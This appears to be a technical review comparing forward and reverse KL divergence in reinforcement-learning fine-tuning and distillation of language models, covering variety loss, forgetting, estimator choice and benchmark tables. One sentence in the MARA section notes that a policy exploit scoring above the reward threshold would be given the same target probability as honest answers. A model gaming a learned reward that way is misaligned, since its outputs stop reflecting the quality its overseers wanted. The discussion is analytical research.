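No experiment has yet isolated the direction of KL as the reason a model keeps or loses variety and old skills. Variety here means that repeated answers to one prompt still include several different good ones, and old skills are those the training did not cover. In the comparison that most clearly favours forward KL, the forward-KL run also trained on stored correct answers, while the reverse-KL run did not. Other studies attribute the loss of variety and old skills to the rewards, the strength of the penalty and the source of the training answers.

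### The experiment that favours forward KL

Li and colleagues, who proposed forward-KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties in *The Choice of Divergence*, start from a common pattern. Reinforcement learning raises the share of problems that a model solves at the first try, while pass@k stalls or falls below the level of the untrained model. They blame reverse KL for narrowing the policy, and they argue that training without a penalty has no safeguard against the same loss. Their method, DPH-RL (Diversity-Preserving Hybrid RL), worked as follows when they taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write database queries in SQL:

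1. Before training, the initial model answers each training question eight times.
2. The 2,248 questions that it gets right at least six times form a "near-perfect" set. The other 6,710 form an exploration set.
3. The model answers each near-perfect question once more. The program stores the answer if it is correct, and otherwise discards the question or moves it to the exploration set.
4. During training, the exploration questions get ordinary reinforcement learning with no penalty.
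5. The near-perfect questions get no reward. The program computes a divergence on their stored answers and adds it to the loss with a weight η.

With forward KL, the loss on a stored answer y is log π_ref(y) − log π(y). The first term is constant, so step 5 amounts to supervised training on the initial model's own correct answers. Li and colleagues call this a form of experience replay, in which a model keeps training on old examples while it learns new ones.

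The training questions all came from Bird, a SQL benchmark. The tests covered Bird, a second SQL benchmark, Spider, and six sets of maths problems. The maths column averages pass@k scores, with k between 8 and 64.

| Training | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| DAPO, no penalty | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 52.6 |
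| Reverse KL | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Stored answers, α = 0.2 | 69.1 | 75.4 | 80.1 | 57.9 |
| Stored answers, α = 0.5 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 82.5 | 56.6 |
| Stored answers, α = 0.8 | 70.4 | 75.8 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Stored answers, forward KL | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 61.0 |
| Stored answers, Jensen–Shannon | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 60.2 |

(The α rows use the numbering of Wang and colleagues, with reverse KL at 0 and forward KL at 1.)

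Forward and reverse KL performed equally well on Bird. Forward KL did better on questions outside the training data, by 5 points on Spider and 12.5 on maths. In a separate test, Li and colleagues built a model that wrote SQL solutions in five styles and sampled 32 answers to each question. After GRPO with a reverse-KL penalty, most outputs had a single style, while forward KL preserved more of the five styles.

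The reverse-KL run used the same settings as DAPO apart from the penalty, which raised pass@16 by about 3 points on Bird and 4 on Spider but lowered the maths average by 4. The damage also depended on the model. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths, average pass@k was 65.4 before training, 68.0 with either DAPO or reverse KL, and 70.4 with forward KL.

### What else differed between the runs

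The reverse-KL run may not have followed the gradient of reverse KL. Li and colleagues put the penalty in the loss and describe it as consistent with the standard GRPO implementation, but they don't name the estimator. GRPO usually uses k3. If they used it too, both runs had a forward-KL gradient at the token level, and the main difference was where the answers came from.

When a behaviour has almost disappeared, it matters a great deal whether the answers come from the current policy or the reference. In the four-answer example, 98% of batches of 16 samples from Policy 1 contain no B, so they cannot restore it. The reference gives B 30% of the time, so only 0.3% of batches of 16 stored reference answers contain no B.

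The runs with α between 0 and 1 are the closest to a control, because they used the same stored answers as the forward-KL run. At α = 0.2, close to reverse KL, the maths average was 57.9. Rehearsing old answers and moving slightly towards forward KL therefore closed three-quarters of the gap between the reverse-KL and forward-KL runs. On Spider, however, the α = 0.2 run did no better than the reverse-KL run, and scores rose steadily as α increased.

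That rise could be an effect of direction, but it could also be an effect of strength. Differentiating the losses shows how hard each one pushes a stored answer's log-probability up, where u is again π/π_ref:

forward KL: 1

α-divergence: (u^(1−α) − u)/α

If the answer has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability, the push is 0.29 at α = 0.2, 0.43 at 0.5, 0.66 at 0.8 and 1 for forward KL. All four runs used η = 0.01, so moving from α = 0.2 to forward KL also made the rehearsal of such an answer more than three times as strong. Strength alone can matter this much. In the Jensen–Shannon runs, raising η from 0.01 to 0.2 lifted Spider pass@16 from 80.8 to 84.1, about as much as moving α from 0.2 to 0.8 did.

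The formulas also show that the α-divergence loss stops raising an answer's probability once it returns to its reference value (u = 1), and lowers it if it rises further. The forward-KL loss keeps pushing a stored answer's probability up, so it is partly extra training on correct solutions. With one stored answer per question, a policy minimises this loss on a question by always giving the stored answer. Covering several solutions to the same question therefore can't explain the result. Any gain in variety has to come from the mix of solutions stored for different questions, and from how that mix generalises.

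The choice of which answers to store also had a large effect. When Li and colleagues kept Jensen–Shannon divergence and changed only the rule for the near-perfect set, Spider pass@16 ranged from 84.1 to 90.3, a wider range than the gap between the forward-KL and reverse-KL runs. Putting every question in both sets gave the top score but cut single-answer accuracy on Bird to 57.4, below plain GRPO's.

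### What the best policy keeps

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the loss of variety follows from the training objective under either direction of KL. They start from the odds between two answers under the best reverse-KL policy, here in logarithms:

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β

Suppose the reference solves a problem by a common method 15% of the time and by a rare method 1% of the time, and is otherwise wrong. If both methods earn a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy uses the common one about 94% of the time and the rare one about 6%. The odds of common to rare stay at 15 to 1 whatever the value of β. If the common method earns 0.02 more reward than the rare one, the odds become 18 to 1 at β = 0.1, but about 7 billion to 1 at β = 0.001.

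At the optimum, forward-KL and reverse-KL penalties both leave the odds between equally rewarded answers unchanged. A checker gives all correct answers the same reward, so forward KL can't produce more variety among them than reverse KL does. This makes the theory in *The Choice of Divergence* hard to accept as it stands.

The formula does not explain the fall in pass@k either. In the example with equal rewards, both methods became about six times more common, and the chance that at least one of 16 answers uses the rare method rose from 15% to 64%. With a 0/1 reward, the best policy under either KL raises the probability of a correct answer on every training prompt that the reference sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. If pass@k falls, training has either missed this optimum or changed the model's behaviour on other prompts.

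An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues shows how far training can end up from the optimum. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. The optimal policy would keep the base model's odds between the two. With ordinary KL penalties, every run but one collapsed to a single number, in most cases 1, which the base model already favoured. A run that collapsed to 2 would contradict the formula.

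A weak penalty does little to resist such a collapse. If chance has doubled the odds of answer 1 over answer 2, a reverse-KL penalty with β = 0.001 favours the rarer answer by only 0.0007 in reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which KL only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that rare successes count for more.

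### Raising the reward for rare good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward so that the best policy gives all good answers the same probability. Their method is Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). In each batch, the program finds the answers whose reward is at least some threshold τ and picks the one with the highest reference probability as the anchor, z. Setting the odds between z and another good answer y to 1 in the formula above, and solving for the reward of y, gives

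new reward of y = R(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

Answers below the threshold keep their original reward. Suppose A, B and D in the four-answer example are all correct, C is wrong, and β is 0.1. A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1, while B gets 1.07 and D gets 1.64. The best policy then gives A, B and D a third of the probability each. With the original rewards, it would give A 67%, B 33% and D 0.1%.

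Subtracting the penalty from the new reward shows what MARA gives up:

R(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)) − β · (log π(y) − log π_ref(y)) = R(z) + β · log π_ref(z) − β · log π(y)

The reference probability of y has cancelled, so every answer above the threshold gets the same target probability, whether the reference gave it often or once in a billion tries. This is desirable when a reliable checker scores the answers. With a learned reward model, however, an exploit that scores above the threshold gets the same target probability as the best honest answer, so the penalty no longer protects against the errors it was meant to limit.

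In the test with two numbers, many MARA runs learned to produce both at nearly equal rates, and MARA gave more variety than ordinary training at similar accuracy under both directions of KL. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat with a learned reward. They scored its answers with a second reward model and counted how many distinct kinds it gave. They built MARA on RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

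| Training | Second reward model | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the reward and 0.25 for the count. The second reward model's scores show no sign that MARA increased exploitation. Forward KL did better than reverse KL in both columns, but the differences could be due to chance. MARA did not improve results on a measure of variety in meaning. In a drug-design task, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than the standard method.

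*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) changes how training fits the target. It argues that reverse KL reinforces the first high-reward solution a policy finds, and instead approximates a forward-KL fit to a target over each group of sampled answers. Unlike a forward-KL penalty, this fit is mass-covering in the textbook sense. But the target covers only the answers just sampled, so it can't bring back a solution that the policy no longer samples.

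### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less than imitation

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, the opposite of what we would expect if reverse KL destroyed old behaviour. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then measured accuracy on the other tasks, on maths and on safety tests. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task about as much as supervised fine-tuning did, with little loss elsewhere. Models forgot much more when fine-tuned on a larger model's answers or on the initial model's own correct answers.

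Lambert describes the result in terms of the two directions of KL, with supervised fine-tuning minimising forward KL and reinforcement learning minimising reverse KL. Both divergences are measured to the target policy, which is the source of the training data for supervised fine-tuning and π* for reinforcement learning. Neither is a penalty on drift from the reference, so the result does not show that a reverse-KL penalty preserves more than a forward-KL penalty.

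Chen and colleagues looked for an explanation in a simulation with an old peak and a new peak. When the model was a single bell curve, it lost 0.64 of the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL while gaining 0.9 of the new one, in line with the textbook picture. When the model had two bell curves, it lost 0.12 of the old peak under forward KL for the same gain, and almost nothing under reverse KL, because one curve could move to the new peak while the other stayed in place.

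In both versions, the forward-KL training data came only from the new peak. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show how much that matters. Let w be the share of a model's output that still goes to the old behaviour, and suppose the model already imitates both behaviours perfectly and they do not overlap. Forward KL from new data alone is then −log(1 − w), which is lowest when w is zero. Reverse KL to a target that gives the old behaviour a share a is

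w · log(w/a) + (1 − w) · log((1 − w)/(1 − a))

which is lowest when w equals a. The table sets a to one half and adds a case that separates the direction from the data, forward KL from the same target.

| Share of old behaviour, w | Forward KL, new data only | Reverse KL, full target | Forward KL, full target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
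| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | No limit |

Once the target includes the old behaviour, forward KL protects it more strongly than reverse KL. In this model, supervised fine-tuning causes forgetting because its data leaves out the old behaviour. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan also prove that if old samples make up a fraction λ of the forward-KL training data, the best model keeps exactly that fraction of old behaviour. For reverse KL, replaying old samples doesn't change the objective, but it prevents small batches from lacking any old behaviour. Both results suggest that the stored answers in DPH-RL would help whichever divergence a developer chose.

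The model puts old and new behaviour in a single distribution. This simplification matters in practice because a language model's old skills mostly concern prompts other than those used in fine-tuning. For example, a target for SQL questions does not specify what should happen on maths questions.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the KL penalty by running GRPO with β at 0.05 and at 0. The two versions showed a similar balance of gains and losses, except for the Llama models trained on instruction following. Chen and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to training on the policy's own current answers. Supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when they regenerated its data from the current model at the start of each epoch.

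This appears to conflict with DPH-RL, where supervised training on the initial model's correct answers prevented forgetting. In *Retaining by Doing*, where such training caused forgetting, it was the only source of learning and was done on the new task itself, with a default learning rate of 10⁻⁴. A rate of 10⁻⁵ reduced the forgetting but did not reach the same accuracy. In DPH-RL, it was an additional loss term with a weight of 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, applied to questions the model could already mostly answer.

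### How far the model has moved

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured KL from the starting model, as a drift penalty would. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up objects. The models trained with reinforcement learning had no KL penalty, yet they forgot less than supervised models with the same accuracy on the new task.

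They looked for a predictor of forgetting in a small network that had learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any label of the right parity as correct, and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Forward KL from the starting network, computed on the digit images, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL explained 93%, total variation explained 80%, and measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL explained 71%.

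Many policies can be equally accurate but differ in their KL from the starting network. Suppose any even label counts as correct for a picture of an even digit, and the starting network gives each of the five even labels 18% and each odd label 2%. Reinforcement learning tends to raise the even labels together to 20% each, which makes the policy always correct at a reverse KL of log(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats. Supervised training on a dataset that labels every even digit "0" leads to a policy that always answers "0", which is also always correct but has a reverse KL of log(1/0.18), or 1.71 nats.

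Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for 0/1 rewards and under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting policy. Neural networks do not meet these conditions exactly, but the experiments still support the idea that the learned distribution matters more than the algorithm. Supervised training on the perfectly accurate labels closest to the starting network caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, and supervised training on the outputs of a reinforcement-learning model matched that model's results.

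These studies use the same two names for quite different quantities.

| Study | Divergence between | Direction | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Policy and initial model | Forward on stored answers; nominally reverse on the policy's answers | Forward on mostly solved training questions; reverse on all of them |
| GX-Chen and colleagues | Policy and reference, as a penalty | Both | Training prompts |
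| Chen and colleagues | Policy and target policy | Forward for supervised training, reverse for reinforcement learning | New task |
| Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan | Model and new data, or model and old-new mixture | Forward to new data, reverse to the mixture | None; a single distribution |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Trained model and starting model | Forward as best predictor; reverse in the theorem | New task |

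The results in *RL's Razor* suggest that a penalty on training prompts may indirectly affect behaviour elsewhere. Chen and colleagues saw little benefit from adding a penalty deliberately, so it is uncertain how much one would help. Shenfeld and colleagues also cannot yet explain why drift on the new task disrupts old skills.

### Reconciling the results

Li and colleagues found that GRPO lost 8 points on maths after SQL training, while both studies of forgetting found that reinforcement learning preserved old skills well. Differences in what was measured probably explain part of this disagreement. On Spider, GRPO raised single-answer accuracy from 71.0 to 73.0 but lowered pass@16 from 93.2 to 80.6. A model can still answer correctly on the first attempt after losing most of its alternative answers. The two studies of forgetting measured accuracy, not pass@k, so they may have missed this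 kind of loss.

The choice of measure also helps explain why other comparisons favour reverse KL. Shah and colleagues got higher accuracy with a reverse-KL gradient (k1 in the reward) than with a forward-KL one (k3 in the loss). They drew all samples from the policy, so their forward-KL runs had no stored answers from which to recover lost behaviour, and average accuracy doesn't measure whether a model can solve a problem in more than one way. Even in the Qwen maths runs by Li and colleagues, forward KL beat reverse KL by 2.4 points on pass@k but only 0.8 on average accuracy, and training without a penalty had the highest average accuracy of the three.

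A small change to DPH-RL would test the direction of KL more fairly. On the same stored answers, a developer could replace the forward-KL loss with u log u − u + 1, whose average over the reference's answers is reverse KL. The developer could then tune each loss's weight until both runs reach the same accuracy on new questions, which would remove the difference in strength. If both runs preserved pass@k and old skills equally well, the stored answers would explain the result, rather than the direction of KL.

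In theory, forward and reverse KL should still differ somewhat for behaviour that has almost disappeared. Under this reverse-KL loss, the push on a stored answer is −u log u. For an answer that has become 300 times rarer (u = 1/300), that is 0.02, compared with 1 under forward KL. Replay brings the lost answer back into training, but only forward KL then pushes hard to restore it.

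## What does the choice change when one model is trained to imitate another?

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to pass a large model's abilities to a smaller, cheaper one. The choice of divergence usually has larger effects in distillation than in a drift penalty, because the student and teacher start far apart.

Unlike the reference in a drift penalty, the teacher is the target, and there is often no reward. Forward and reverse KL both reach zero only when the student equals the teacher, so the direction does not change the ideal result. The direction changes what the student learns when the student falls short, because it is too small or training stops first. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) confirm in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that the direction hardly matters once the two models are close, as with small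 drifts from a reference.

### Whose text, and which direction

A distillation program compares the two models' next-token distributions at each position in some text. A developer has to decide who writes that text and which KL to compute at each position. Writing π_T for the teacher and π for the student, the KLs of whole answers split as follows:

KL(π_T‖π) = forward KL at each token, summed over answers written by the teacher

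KL(π‖π_T) = reverse KL at each token, summed over answers written by the student

Both sums are averages over many answers. Zhao, Xin and colleagues point out in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) that this split explains why most methods pair teacher text with forward KL and student text with reverse KL. A program that works token by token can compute either KL on either text, which gives four combinations.

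| Text from | KL at each token | Similar to | Errors it mostly leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Forward | Supervised fine-tuning | What the student does after its own mistakes |
| Teacher | Reverse | Reinforcement learning on stored data | What the student does after its own mistakes; teacher tokens the student almost never picks |
| Student | Forward | DAgger, in which an expert labels the learner's own attempts | How to continue openings the student never writes |
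| Student | Reverse | Reinforcement learning with a score for every token | How to continue openings the student never writes; teacher tokens the student almost never picks |

Suppose the student takes a wrong first step in 30% of its solutions and the teacher does so in 0.1%. After such a step, the teacher would usually go back and fix it, while the student would carry on. The positions where the student could learn to recover have a weight of 0.001 in the loss on teacher text, compared with 0.3 on student text. Changing the direction of KL does not make up for how rarely these positions appear in teacher text.

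Suppose the teacher uses a method 30% of the time and the student uses it 0.1% of the time. The choice of method comes right after the prompt, so teacher text and student text both include it. As with answer B in Policy 1, forward KL pushes the method's first token up by 0.299 and reverse KL by 0.006. The method's later steps have a weight of 0.3 on teacher text and 0.001 on student text. Forward KL on student text can still teach the method, because the student starts to write the opening and later batches then include the rest. Reverse KL on student text may never make the opening likely enough for this to happen. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about teacher modes that the student does not visit.

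### The first losses for language models

Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, argued that a small student cannot cover everything a large teacher might write. Under forward KL, they expected it to spread probability onto text that the teacher would almost never produce. They minimised the reverse KL of whole answers instead:

L = E_π[log π(y | x) − log π_T(y | x)]

MiniLLM uses the cumulative gradient described earlier, which sums the log-ratios from each token onwards. To reduce noise, it computes the current token's part with an exact sum over the vocabulary and uses sampling only for the later tokens.

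In the plain version, students produced degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, to which the teacher assigned high probability. Gu and colleagues reduced this by sampling each token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. The sum of log-ratios also favoured short answers, so much that students produced empty ones. Gu and colleagues therefore averaged the later log-ratios instead of summing them. With these changes, the update is no longer the exact gradient of the loss above.

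Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, separated the choice of text from the choice of divergence. Their method, generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), minimises

L = (1 − λ) · E_data[D] + λ · E_student[D]

where D is any divergence between next-token distributions, averaged over the answer, and λ is the share of student-written text. Besides the two KLs, they tried a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence with a weight w between 0 and 1:

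JSD_w = w · KL(π_T‖m) + (1 − w) · KL(π‖m), where m = w · π_T + (1 − w) · π

GKD can use a generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence with weight w, whose gradient behaves like that of forward KL when w is near 0 and reverse KL when w is near 1. GKD does not differentiate through sampling, so its gradient leaves out the effect of each sampled token on later tokens, which MiniLLM includes.

Agarwal and colleagues distilled a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters into students with 77 to 800 million. On news summaries, moving from forward to reverse KL made the samples less varied but often better, especially at a sampling temperature of 1. The gap in quality narrowed at lower temperatures. The best divergence depended on the task, and for their main comparison they chose forward KL for summaries and arithmetic, and w = 0.1 for translation.

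DistiLLM, published by Ko and colleagues in 2024, uses a "skewed" KL that mixes some of the teacher into the second argument:

skewed forward KL = KL(π_T‖w · π_T + (1 − w) · π)

Skewed KL also has a reverse version, KL(π‖w · π + (1 − w) · π_T). The mixture keeps the ratio inside the logarithm below 1/w, which makes training more stable. It also limits the penalty for losing a behaviour. With w at 0.1, the penalty is at most 2.3 per unit of lost probability, while ordinary forward KL has no limit. But this limit also weakens recovery of a lost behaviour. If the reference in the four-answer example is the teacher and Policy 1 is the student, skewed forward KL pushes B up by 0.008, hardly more than reverse KL does.

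### The same optimum by different routes

Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, rejected the argument that had made reverse KL popular, which was that it is mode-seeking. Like GX-Chen and colleagues, they traced mode-seeking to the textbook case of a single bell curve, which does not apply to a language model's next-token distribution. They also showed that the gradients of both KLs vanish only when student and teacher agree. In toy runs, students trained with either KL matched the teacher by epoch 200, whatever the shape of its distribution. Real distillation stops after perhaps 10 or 20 epochs, so what the student learns first matters. In the toy runs, forward KL first fitted the tokens with high teacher probability (the head of the distribution), while reverse KL first fitted those with low teacher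 probability (the tail).

Wu and colleagues therefore weighted the two KLs at each position by how badly the student fitted the head and the tail. They distilled a 6.7-billion-parameter LLaMA model into a 1.1-billion-parameter one and scored the student's answers on three instruction-following tests by their overlap with reference answers.

| Loss | Dolly | S-NI | UnNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 22.2 | 28.1 | 26.9 |
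| Reverse KL | 24.0 | 28.9 | 27.9 |
| Equal mix | 24.1 | 31.0 | 30.5 |
| Adaptive mix | 24.4 | 31.4 | 31.1 |

Most of the gain came from using both directions at all, and the adaptive weights added about half a point.

The argument that both directions of the divergence share an optimum holds when the student can match the teacher at every prefix. A model with a sixth of the teacher's parameters probably can't, and in that case training for more epochs would not make the two directions produce the same student. Zucchet and Linderman show this with a toy model whose weights are shared across contexts. The two directions give nearly the same result when there are few contexts, but produce models with different entropies when there are many.

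For forward KL they derive the size of the effect. Scaling the last layer's weights by a common factor scales every logit z, the score that the model turns into a token's probability. The slope of forward KL with respect to a logit is π − π_T. At an optimum, a small rescaling cannot lower the loss, so the sum of (π − π_T) · z averages to zero. Since log π is z minus a constant at each prefix, log π has the same average under the student as under the teacher, and it follows that

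student's entropy = teacher's entropy + remaining forward KL

A student that ends 0.2 nats per token away from a teacher with an entropy of 0.3 will therefore have an entropy of 0.5. Ordinary pretraining minimizes forward KL with the training text as teacher, and the OLMo 2 models fit the equation closely. Reverse KL has no such identity. It usually lowers entropy, although in the toy model it raised entropy when the task became too hard.

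Luong, Tran and Chen (2026), in *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation*, found that reverse KL aligns the tail poorly, which seems to contradict Wu and colleagues. But the effect on a tail token depends on whether the student produces it too often or too rarely. If the teacher gives a token 0.1% probability and the student gives it 10%, as with D in Policy 2, reverse KL pushes it down about four times as hard as forward KL does. If the teacher gives a token 1% and the student gives it 0.01%, forward KL pushes it up about 20 times as hard as reverse KL does, provided the rest of the distribution roughly matches. *ToDi*, by Jung, Yoon and colleagues, builds on this difference by choosing the mix of forward and reverse KL separately for each token.

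Temperature may also have biased the comparisons. Many distillation methods divide the logits by a temperature above 1, which flattens the teacher's distribution and gives its less likely tokens more influence. *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (Luong and Chen, 2026) found that reverse KL beat forward KL at a temperature of 1, but forward KL consistently won at higher temperatures.

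### Distilling 70 billion parameters into 8 billion

The 70B-to-8B experiment by Tang and Munos, mentioned earlier, also tested k3 on two models that differ a lot. The teacher and student were both Llama 3.1 instruction models. The student answered the 7,500 MATH training problems, with four samples per gradient estimate, and the researchers tracked the reverse KL of whole answers.

| Gradient | What it follows | Reverse KL during training |
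|---|---|---|
| k3 in the loss, token by token | Forward KL at each token | Little progress |
| Correct gradient, token by token | Reverse KL at each token, without later drift | Fell |
| Whole answer | Full reverse KL | Fell faster |
| Whole answer, minus the average of the other answers | Full reverse KL, less noise | Fell faster still |
| Whole answer, without the log-ratios of earlier tokens | Full reverse KL, less noise | Fell faster still |

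In their reward training, k3 and the correct gradient had performed almost equally, but in imitation training the choice of estimator determined whether the measured divergence fell much.

This is strong evidence against using k3 in the loss to minimise reverse KL, but much weaker evidence against forward KL. The experiment tracked only reverse KL, while k3's gradient, as derived earlier, is that of forward KL. It also used sampled tokens, and as in the four-answer example, small samples mostly miss the tokens that k3 would push up hardest. An exact sum over the vocabulary would always include them. Tang and Munos did not report whether the students with lower KL solved more problems.

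### The four combinations compared

Training the student on its own text with reverse KL has become the standard form of on-policy distillation. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* presents the method as combining an advantage of reinforcement learning, that the student trains on its own text, with an advantage of supervised fine-tuning, that it gets feedback on every token. Zhao and colleagues list Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the models whose developers have used it.

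They also tested all four combinations with exact sums over the vocabulary, which avoids the sampling problem of the 70B-to-8B experiment. They distilled Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters into one of 0.6 billion, training for 1,000 steps on maths problems. The table gives the student's MATH500 results with the 4-billion-parameter teacher. Answers could be up to 4,096 tokens long in training and 8,192 in testing.

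| Text from | KL | Average accuracy | Pass@3 | Answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Forward | 46.4 | 60.7 | 2,031 |
| Student | Reverse | 47.4 | 60.0 | 8,189 |
| Teacher | Forward | 42.1 | 57.1 | 6,257 |
| Teacher | Reverse | 43.5 | 56.1 | 7,951 |

Training on student text helped under both directions of KL, and raised average accuracy by 3.6 points in the long runs across four tests and both teachers. Reverse KL added 1.2 points to average accuracy but had a slightly lower pass@k, which suggests less varied answers. Its students also kept writing until they hit the 8,192-token limit. Since their accuracy held up, they probably often reached an answer and then failed to stop.

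When training covered only the first 128 tokens of each answer, reverse KL's lead in average accuracy grew to 3.7 points and answers no longer became excessively long. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) also trained on short openings and found that reverse KL on text the student generated worked best. Forward KL on student text still helped, but on teacher text it often left the student worse than before training.

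The loss of variety comes mainly from the direction of KL. Zucchet and Linderman distilled three Qwen3 teachers into the same small student, varying the KL direction and whether the student wrote the training text. Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and both kinds of text. Training on the student's own text raised entropy slightly, by a third to a half as much as switching from reverse to forward KL did.

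Lower entropy can hurt performance if reinforcement learning follows. In one comparison by Zhao and colleagues, the student distilled with reverse KL on its own text fell from about 45% to 36% on MATH500 during reinforcement learning. The student distilled with forward KL rose from about 40% to 45%, so choosing the student with the higher score before reinforcement learning would have produced the worse final model.

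In long training, mixing forward and reverse KL gave a better compromise only when forward KL had most of the weight. That mixture kept nearly all of reverse KL's accuracy and a stable answer length, while an equal mixture still produced overlong answers. Another method used only reverse KL and gradually lengthened the training answers as long as entropy stayed above a threshold. With the smaller teacher, this raised average accuracy over the four tests from 36.4 to 40.0 and cut average answer length from 8,185 tokens to 2,688. Most of the accuracy gain came from MATH500, and accuracy fell slightly on two of the other tests.

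*UOPD* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) switches between forward and reverse KL depending on the turn. Its students act over many turns, for example in a simulated household. When the teacher gives the student's proposed action a low probability, the program carries out an action from the teacher instead, and the student learns to imitate it, which minimises forward KL on average. All other turns use reverse KL. In a preliminary test without any training, one teacher action at a low-confidence turn raised the student's success rate from about 14% to 26%, while one at a random turn raised it to 16%. So it can be worth generating text from the teacher at the few points where the student goes wrong.

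In self-distillation, the teacher is the student itself, given extra information such as feedback on the task. This information makes the teacher's answers less varied, and training the student with reverse KL reduces variety further. In Zucchet and Linderman's runs on chemistry questions, entropy collapsed under reverse KL because each less varied student became the next teacher. They also note that one self-distillation paper describes its loss as reverse KL, but its code computes forward KL.

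### One sampled token, or the top few

The most common form of on-policy distillation evaluates only the token that the student sampled, instead of computing an exact sum, because this takes the least compute, according to *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026). This again ties the choice of estimator to the choice of divergence, since samples from the student suit reverse KL but estimate forward KL badly. Two results about drift penalties also apply here. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) confirms that k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient for a fixed prefix. However, a token-by-token update is still biased for the whole answer, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

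Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, identify three practical failures of the sampled-token version. The signal is uneven across tokens, the teacher becomes unreliable on student text unlike its own, and differences in how the two models split text into tokens produce false disagreements. They instead compute reverse KL over the teacher's most probable tokens. Together with changes to sampling and the masking of special tokens, this improved performance by 19.8% over sampled-token baselines.

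The loss depends on which model picks the top tokens. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes the common practice of keeping the student's top tokens, 16 in its experiments, and dropping the rest. If we treat the four answers as tokens again, with Policy 1 as the student, and keep only the student's top two, A and C, then B drops out of the loss. If the program rescales both models' probabilities over A and C, the measured KL is 0.008, while the true value is 0.358.

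*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines the remaining tokens into one, which brings the measured KL back to 0.353. But the gradient still doesn't distinguish between the tail tokens, so it pushes B and D up equally, although only B is too rare. The paper reports little benefit from raising K beyond a moderate value, which it attributes to the student's probability being concentrated in its top tokens. However, those top tokens may still leave out some of the teacher's likely tokens.

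Keeping the teacher's top tokens guarantees that B stays in the loss. *D^2-OPD* (2026) does this with forward KL and explains why the program should not rescale the student's probabilities. For a set S of top tokens and a target q on that set,

KL(q‖π) = −log π(S) + KL(q‖π rescaled to S)

Suppose the target splits its probability 2 to 1 between two tokens, and the student gives them 2% and 1%. If the student's two probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, they match the target exactly and the loss is zero. Without rescaling, the loss is −log 0.03, or 3.5 nats, and it pushes the student's other 97% towards the two tokens.

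### Which traits carry over

For visible behaviour, the evidence mostly matches what the gradients would lead us to expect. Reverse KL tends to lose the teacher's less common answers, and forward KL keeps more of them but leaves the student more uncertain than the teacher. Traits that never appear in the training text behave differently, as in subliminal learning, where a student picks up a teacher's trait from text unrelated to it.

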